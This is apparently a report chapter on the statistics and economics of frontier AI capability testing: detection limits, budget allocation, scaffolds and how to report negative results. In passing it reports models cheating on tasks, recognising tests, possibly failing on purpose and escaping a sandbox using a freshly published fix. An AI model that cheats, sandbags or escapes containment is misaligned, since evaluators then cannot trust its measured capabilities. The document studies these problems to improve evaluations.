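Fees could fund a clearinghouse. A charge of 0.1% of revenue would raise $500,000 from a developer at the RAISE Act's threshold of $500 million in annual revenue, and $20 million from one with $20 billion. Unlike a fixed public budget, this income would grow with the companies' revenue. It would probably not match changes in the cost of testing exactly, because a small company can release a very capable model.

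Checking a developer's own tests is the cheapest option and works well for catching false records. Suppose a company makes 1,000 attempts and wrongly counts 20 successes as failures. An outsider who reads 150 of the records at random has about a 96% chance of finding at least one of the 20. At an hour per record and $100 an hour, the review would cost $15,000. It would not reveal that the company had used a poor scaffold or left out the most worrying task. To find those problems, the outsider needs to run some attempts of their own. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) similarly argues for verifiable evidence over faith in institutions.

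### Dividing $1 million among three dangers

Even a tester with money, time and full access has to decide which danger to look for. Suppose AISI had $1 million to test one model and divided it as follows:

- $100,000 for ten cyber tasks at $10 an attempt. This pays for 1,000 attempts at each task and gives a detection limit of 0.3%.
- $400,000 for ten long software tasks at $2,600 an attempt. This pays for 15 attempts at each and gives a limit of 18%.
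- $500,000 for biology.

Testing for software skills gets four times as much money as testing for cyber skills, yet its detection limit is 60 times higher. AISI's budget alone therefore doesn't show which skills its tests are best able to detect.

One response is to aim for the same detection limit everywhere. For a given limit p, every task needs the same number of attempts, so the spending on a group of tasks is

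spending = number of tasks × cost per attempt × ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

If two groups have the same number of tasks, equal limits require spending on each in proportion to its cost per attempt. Here that means $260 on software for every dollar on cyber. With $500,000 for the two groups, AISI could make 19 attempts at every task. It would spend $1,900 on cyber and $494,000 on software, and both limits would be 15%. The software limit would barely improve, while the cyber limit would lose nearly all its precision. Lowering the software limit to 0.3% instead would cost $26 million.

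Equal limits look fair but ignore what a missed capability would lead to. Another approach is to minimise the harm that the test can be expected to miss. For one task, this is

expected missed harm = H × q × (1 − p)ⁿ

where H is the harm if the capability goes unnoticed, q is the probability that the model has it, p is the pass rate if it does, and n is the number of attempts. The tester should always buy the attempt that reduces the total most per dollar.

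Suppose H and q are the same for every cyber and software task, and p is 5%. A first attempt at either kind of task is equally likely to reveal the capability, but a cyber attempt costs 1/260 as much, so the tester starts there. Each failure makes another attempt less valuable, since a capability with a 5% pass rate would probably have appeared already. After about 108 failures, the tester gets more for each dollar by switching to software tasks.

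| Rule for dividing $500,000 | Cyber spending | Cyber limit | Software spending | Software limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original split | $100,000 | 0.3% | $390,000 | 18% |
| Equal detection limits | $1,900 | 15% | $494,000 | 15% |
| Least expected missed harm | $32,000 | 0.9% | $468,000 | 15% |

The original split leaves $10,000 of the software money unused, because another attempt at all ten tasks would cost $26,000. The last rule gives nearly the same software limit as the second and keeps the cyber limit low.

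This division depends much more on the assumed pass rate than on the amount of harm. If missing a software capability were ten times as harmful, the tester would switch to software after about 64 attempts per cyber task instead of 108; if missing a cyber capability were ten times as harmful, the switch would come after about 153. But if the assumed pass rate were 0.3% for both kinds of task, the tester should make about 1,850 attempts at each of the ten cyber tasks before starting on software, at a total cost of $185,000. A tester who is worried about rare successes therefore has good reason to spend heavily on cheap tasks, while one who expects a capable model to succeed fairly often should move on quickly.

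In biology, $500,000 might not pay for any laboratory trial, because the fixed costs alone would probably exceed that. Without those costs, $500,000 would pay for 40 participants at Active Site's average price of $12,400 each, or 20 with AI and 20 without. If one participant without AI succeeded, at least seven with AI would have to succeed for the difference to be statistically significant.

The money would go further on planning exercises. Paying 60 biologists $100 an hour for 16 hours each would cost $96,000, and four two-hour gradings of each plan would add $48,000. AISI could run three such exercises for $432,000, each on a different dangerous procedure, and have enough left to run existing written tests. It would learn whether the model improves people's plans, but not whether people could carry out those plans.

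The value of a test depends on its chance of finding a capability as well as on the harm that capability could do. An epidemic could do far more damage than most cyberattacks, but that alone doesn't justify spending the whole $1 million on biology, because a trial too small to detect a doubling of the success rate has little chance of changing a decision. AISI would do better to save the money until it can pay for a larger trial. If it set aside $500,000 for each of 13 models a year, it would have $6.5 million, enough for the two laboratory trials a year that METR proposes, with $2.7 million left to make them larger. Each trial would cover only one or two of the 13 models, and AISI would have to judge the others from written tests and planning exercises.

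## The Kimi K3 assessment and developers' safety reports: what a limited test lets anyone claim

On 23 July 2026, the British and American public testers published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI had released a week earlier. Moonshot planned to publish the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) by 27 July, which would let anyone download and alter the model. The testers called their assessment preliminary. Two weeks earlier, OpenAI had made a firmer statement about its own GPT-5.6 models but gave fewer details of the main test behind it.

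### Seven days with Kimi K3

UK AISI and CAISI reported two tests. The first, ExploitBench, is a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University that uses 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. A model tries to turn each flaw into a working attack and earns credit for intermediate stages. The most serious outcome is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker hijack the target. The second, The Last Ones, consisted of ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens each.

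The table adds the American average on ExploitBench from Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*.

| Result | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Strongest US models, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | 76% |
| Tasks with arbitrary code execution | 0 of 41 | – | 20 of 41 |
| Step reached on The Last Ones | 17 of 32 | 11 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |

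The testers concluded that Kimi K3 was significantly behind the newest leading models but ahead of GLM-5.2. It succeeded in one of ten attempts at The Last Ones, which showed that it could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once it had access.

The ranking is secure, because a gap between 0 and 20 out of 41 is too large to be luck. It is much less certain how dangerous Kimi K3 is by itself. If it made one attempt at each ExploitBench task, as the count of 41 suggests, then 41 failures put its average pass rate for code execution below about 7%. If the rate were 7% on every task, the worst case this allows, ten attempts at each would produce code execution on about 21 tasks, as many as the strongest models averaged in the published test.

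The success rate estimated from the single success on The Last Ones is just as imprecise, with an exact 95% confidence interval from 0.3% to 45%. AISI estimated that a full-length attempt costs $46 with GLM-5.2. If Kimi K3 cost the same, that interval would put the expected cost per success between about $100 and $18,000.

In this preliminary assessment, the testers ran only a selection of their cyber tests because of the way Moonshot hosted the model. They estimated Kimi K3's overall cyber capability from ExploitBench alone, so they gave it a wider confidence interval than other models. They published no token limit for ExploitBench and no costs. AISI's usual comparison also includes 70 short cyber tasks with five attempts each, and AISI planned to test Kimi K3 that way once the weights were public. CAISI's full assessment of GLM-5.2 had taken about three weeks and also covered general abilities,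 safeguards and security (CAISI, 2026).

### How developers rule out a threshold

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) rates all three GPT-5.6 models (Sol, Terra and Luna) below the company's Critical level in cybersecurity. The main evidence is an internal test called VulnLMP, in which Sol searched widely used, well-protected software for unknown flaws and tried to turn them into attacks. Some searches lasted several days. Sol found credible flaws and gained partial control through some of them, but it never produced a complete attack.

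VulnLMP is probably a better test of the Critical level than ExploitBench, since it uses real software and gives the model a lot of computing power. But the company does not say how many projects or attempts the test included, or how many tokens and dollars were spent on it. The detection limit would be 63% after three failed attempts at a project, but 1% after 300.

| | Kimi K3 assessment | GPT-5.6 Sol, VulnLMP |
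|---|---|---|
| Claim | Significantly behind leading models | Below the Critical level |
| Attempts | 41 and 10 | Not stated |
| Token limit | 100 million on The Last Ones, otherwise not stated | Not stated |
| Cost | Not stated | Not stated |
| Warning to readers | Preliminary, with a wider interval | Tests show a lower bound on capability |

Sometimes a developer or tester bases its conclusion on other evidence. METR (2026) estimated Sol's time horizon at 71 hours, with a 95% interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. The upper end is more than five years of full-time work. METR had discarded attempts in which the model cheated, which left no data for several of the most informative long tasks. It still judged Sol to be below OpenAI's Critical level for AI self-improvement, based on other scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. This approach is reasonable, and METR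 is open about it, but a trend is least useful when a model's capabilities jump suddenly.

Anthropic also based its judgement about Claude Opus 5 and novel weapons partly on a comparison, finding that the model posed no more chemical or biological risk than Claude Mythos 5. This saves an expensive round of testing, but any mistake in the judgement about Mythos 5 carries over to Opus 5.

### From "no success" to "cannot"

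A tester who sees only failures can calculate a detection limit, but the calculation assumes that each attempt was a fair trial. UK AISI examined that assumption in a study in which nine models each attempted 71 cyber tasks ten times, for a total of 6,390 attempts. Researchers read a sample of the failures, then used software to search more widely for the problems they had found.

One model did not engage with the task in at least 30% of its attempts. It repeatedly submitted a refusal as its answer, and called the submission tool 60,000 times in 710 attempts. Three others tended to give up gradually, by declaring the task impossible, asking for help or writing instructions for the user. Two models hardly used their reasoning mode even though the testers had set it to high. UK AISI calls a failure "spurious" if slightly more elicitation would remove it. It did not measure how many failures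 were spurious, but the newest models showed few of these problems in the ten unsolved tasks it scanned closely.

Refusals weaken a test even if they are spread evenly. When three of ten failed attempts are refusals, only seven count, and the detection limit rises from 26% to 35%. If a model refuses every attempt at certain tasks, the test can't show whether it is able to do them, however many attempts the tester pays for.

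A tester with little money is also likely to use only one scaffold and treat the result as a measure of the model itself. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 does better on long cyber tasks when the scaffold condenses earlier work and keeps the important parts. The company also cites AISI tests in which raising the token limit from 10 million to 100 million improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. It wants testers to call a result a lower bound when scores are still rising.

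Trying several scaffolds need not cost more than using one. Suppose a tester has the budget for 30 attempts and a choice of three scaffolds, and the model has a 20% pass rate with one of them and no chance with the others. If the tester picks one scaffold at random for all 30 attempts, the chance of seeing at least one success is about a third. Making ten attempts with each scaffold raises that chance to 89%.

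Further training can raise performance too. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6-Cyber for security work, and it beat Sol at turning known flaws into working attacks. Most people cannot retrain a closed model, but anyone with enough skill and computing power can retrain an open one. Testers who want to know what Kimi K3 could do after its release would therefore have to try some training themselves. AISI did no special elicitation on the open models in its comparison and acknowledges that it probably underestimated them slightly. UK AISI's *Science of Evaluations* lists a protocol for elicitation experiments, published in July 2025, so testers have a structured way to do this.

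All of this arithmetic assumes that the model performs as well as it can. OpenAI describes a test in which Apollo Research indicated to GPT-5.5 that high scores might block its release or cause it to lose abilities. The model's reasoning showed clear signs that it recognised a test in 52% of these samples and in none of the control samples, but it still answered almost every question correctly. OpenAI also found that, on a set of alignment tests, GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned about how it was being tested or graded more often than GPT-5.5 did, though it hardly ever did so in simulations of ordinary use. If a model did fail on purpose, paying for more attempts would only make the false result look more certain.

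### Dangers that nobody tested directly

Developers often test what is cheap to test and infer the rest. OpenAI's Critical level for biology covers helping experts create a dangerous new threat. Besides expert probing and outside tests, OpenAI checked for this with three design problems that a model can solve on a computer, such as predicting which altered virus shells will package properly. Sol scored below the threshold on all three, with 0.529 against a threshold of 0.600 on the virus-shell problem. OpenAI set the other two thresholds partly from a survey of 20 experts, so part of the uncertainty is about where those thresholds should be.

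Outside testers at SecureBio thought that GPT-5.6 could substantially help some people, including laboratory experts with little computing experience, though they noted important weaknesses in its judgement. Their finding does not contradict the rating, but it shows how much the rating depends on whether three computer problems capture the danger.

OpenAI did not report running VulnLMP on Terra or Luna. It applied Sol's result to them because they are smaller and do worse on cheaper cyber tests. This is sensible if a larger model can do everything a smaller one can, but that isn't always true. Terra scored highest of the three on 60 questions about practical laboratory knowledge when refusals counted as correct, though with so few questions its lead may be luck.

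Omitting results from a report can matter as much as omitting tasks from the test. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of passing each of 20 tasks on any one attempt, and makes ten attempts at each. On average, it will fail every attempt at 12 tasks and succeed at least once on the other eight. A report that described only those 12 tasks would contain 120 failures and no successes. Every reported result would be accurate, but together they would seem to rule out any pass rate above 2.5%, when the true rate is 5%. This is similar to stopping a test when the result looks convenient, except that the tester chooses what to leave out after the test is over.

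Developers can have good reasons for changing or dropping tests. OpenAI replaced one self-improvement test because models had nearly mastered it and another because some of its problems had no solution under test conditions. It also ran only 34 of the 40 tasks in a test of attacks on web applications because of technical difficulties. The company gave these reasons, so readers can judge the changes.

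Even a complete report can leave small discrepancies unexplained. The same document gives GPT-5.5 two successes in ten attempts on The Last Ones, while AISI had reported three in May. A second set of attempts or a different version of the model could explain this, and the difference could easily be due to chance. A public list of every set of attempts, including those that testers later discarded, would settle the matter.

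### When a test overstates the danger

Most of the biases above hide capabilities, but a tester can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports the success rate of whichever scaffold did best on its hardest set of tests. This is the right way to test whether an attack is possible, because an attacker can also choose the best scaffold, but it tends to exaggerate how often the attack works. If four scaffolds all have a true success rate of 10% and each gets 20 attempts, the highest measured rate will be about 17% on average. The tester can correct this by choosing a scaffold on one set of attempts and measuring its success rate on another.

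Combining attempts has a similar effect. When OpenAI ran ExploitBench itself, it gave a model credit for any stage it reached in at least one of five attempts. A stage that the model reaches in 20% of attempts would then be credited 67% of the time. This scoring is useful for estimating the limit of a model's capability, but the scores are not comparable with those from single attempts.

A success may also show a different capability from the one the tester was looking for. In one of Irregular's challenges, Sol had to escape from a sealed software environment. It found a security fix that the software's maintainers had added 55 minutes before the attempt began, worked out the underlying flaw from the fix, and escaped. This capability is dangerous because the maintainers did not release a version with the fix for another four days. But the success is little evidence of whether Sol could have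 found the flaw without seeing the fix.

Missing defences are a larger source of exaggeration. AISI tested Sol on The Last Ones, which is undefended, and on Doing Life, a range with antivirus software on every machine and no outdated network protocols. Sol solved The Last Ones in seven of ten attempts but never finished Doing Life, although it reached step 21 of 23 three times. AISI considers the two ranges similar in difficulty overall, so defences alone may not explain the gap. Irregular tested Sol on real products with their normal defences in place, and Sol solved 19 of 197 challenges and none of the nine hardest. Failing nine different challenges is still consistent with an average pass rate of up to 28%.

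### From "cannot" to "safe to release"

Knowing what a model can do does not settle whether a company should release it, because safeguards also matter. A weaker model without safeguards may be more useful to criminals than a capable model with strong ones. UK AISI and CAISI switched off the American models' safeguards for their comparison, while Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. The comparison therefore shows which models are more skilled, but someone choosing between the public versions might get more help from Kimi K3, since GPT-5.6 Sol refused most of the hacking challenges in *Beyond Success Rate*.

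A release decision also has to hold for as long as people can use the model, and negative results lose value over time. When a tester spends T dollars without a success, the expected cost per success is at least about T/3. If the price of the capability falls by a factor of r each year, and attackers can spend A dollars per success, that lower limit stays above their budget for

useful life in years = ln(T / 3A) / ln(r)

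Suppose a tester spends $9,000 without a success and the attackers of concern can spend $1,000. If prices fall fivefold a year, the result is useful for about eight months, and if they fall tenfold, for about six. If the tester spends less than three times the attackers' budget, the result offers no protection even on the day of the test. The formula ignores improvements in scaffolds, so the result is probably useful for less time than these estimates.

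The same model can also score differently from one evaluation to the next. Sol's averages in Irregular's first report were higher than in its later comparison with GPT-6 Astra. They fell from 98% to 94% on simulated network attacks and from 91% to 85% on finding and exploiting software flaws. The difference may be due to changes in the challenges or the scaffold, or to chance.

New information can weaken a safety claim even without new test scores. After companies disclosed incidents in cyber tests, Anthropic raised its estimate of the catastrophic risk posed by misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty.

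A result for one model is an even weaker guide to the next. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) rated GPT-6 Astra as Critical in cybersecurity eight weeks after the company ruled that level out for GPT-5.6. Both ratings may be right, because they concern different models. But a government that had planned its defences around the first rating would have needed to change them less than two months later.

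### How to state a negative result

A useful report of a negative result states what the tester tried, how much it cost and what the failures rule out. The table gives these details for Claude Opus 4.5 on The Last Ones, using AISI's April comparison and later price estimate. The last column shows whether OpenAI recommends including the item in third-party testers' reports.

| Item | Claude Opus 4.5 on The Last Ones | On OpenAI's list? |
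|---|---|---|
| Claim | The model did not take over this network in the attempts made | Yes |
| Task | One undefended network of about 20 machines; 32 steps; about 20 hours for an expert | Yes |
| Attempts | 5, with no successes | Yes |
| Token limit | 100 million per attempt | Yes |
| Money spent | At most about $425 on tokens | Yes |
| Detection limit | 45% | No |
| Lowest plausible cost per success | About $190 | Only after a success |
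| Elicitation | One simple scaffold with standard hacking tools | Yes |
| Signs of a fair trial | About 11 steps completed on average in later tests, so the agent was working on the task | Yes |
| Expiry date | None to set: an attacker with $1,000 might already afford a success | No |

Stated this way, the result is much weaker than "Claude Opus 4.5 cannot take over a company network". Suppose developers wanted to claim that the model would be safe for a year against attackers who can spend $1,000 per success. If prices fall fivefold in that year, the lowest plausible cost of a success would have to be $5,000 today. Showing this would take about 175 failed attempts, at a cost of $15,000, and the claim would still cover only this network and this scaffold.

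OpenAI's list is the most complete existing reporting standard, and it includes checks for cheating, refusals and deliberate failure. It is voluntary and omits a detection limit and an expiry date. Neither the EU's Code of Practice nor California's law sets a number of attempts. AISI and its partners in other countries are still drafting international guidance.
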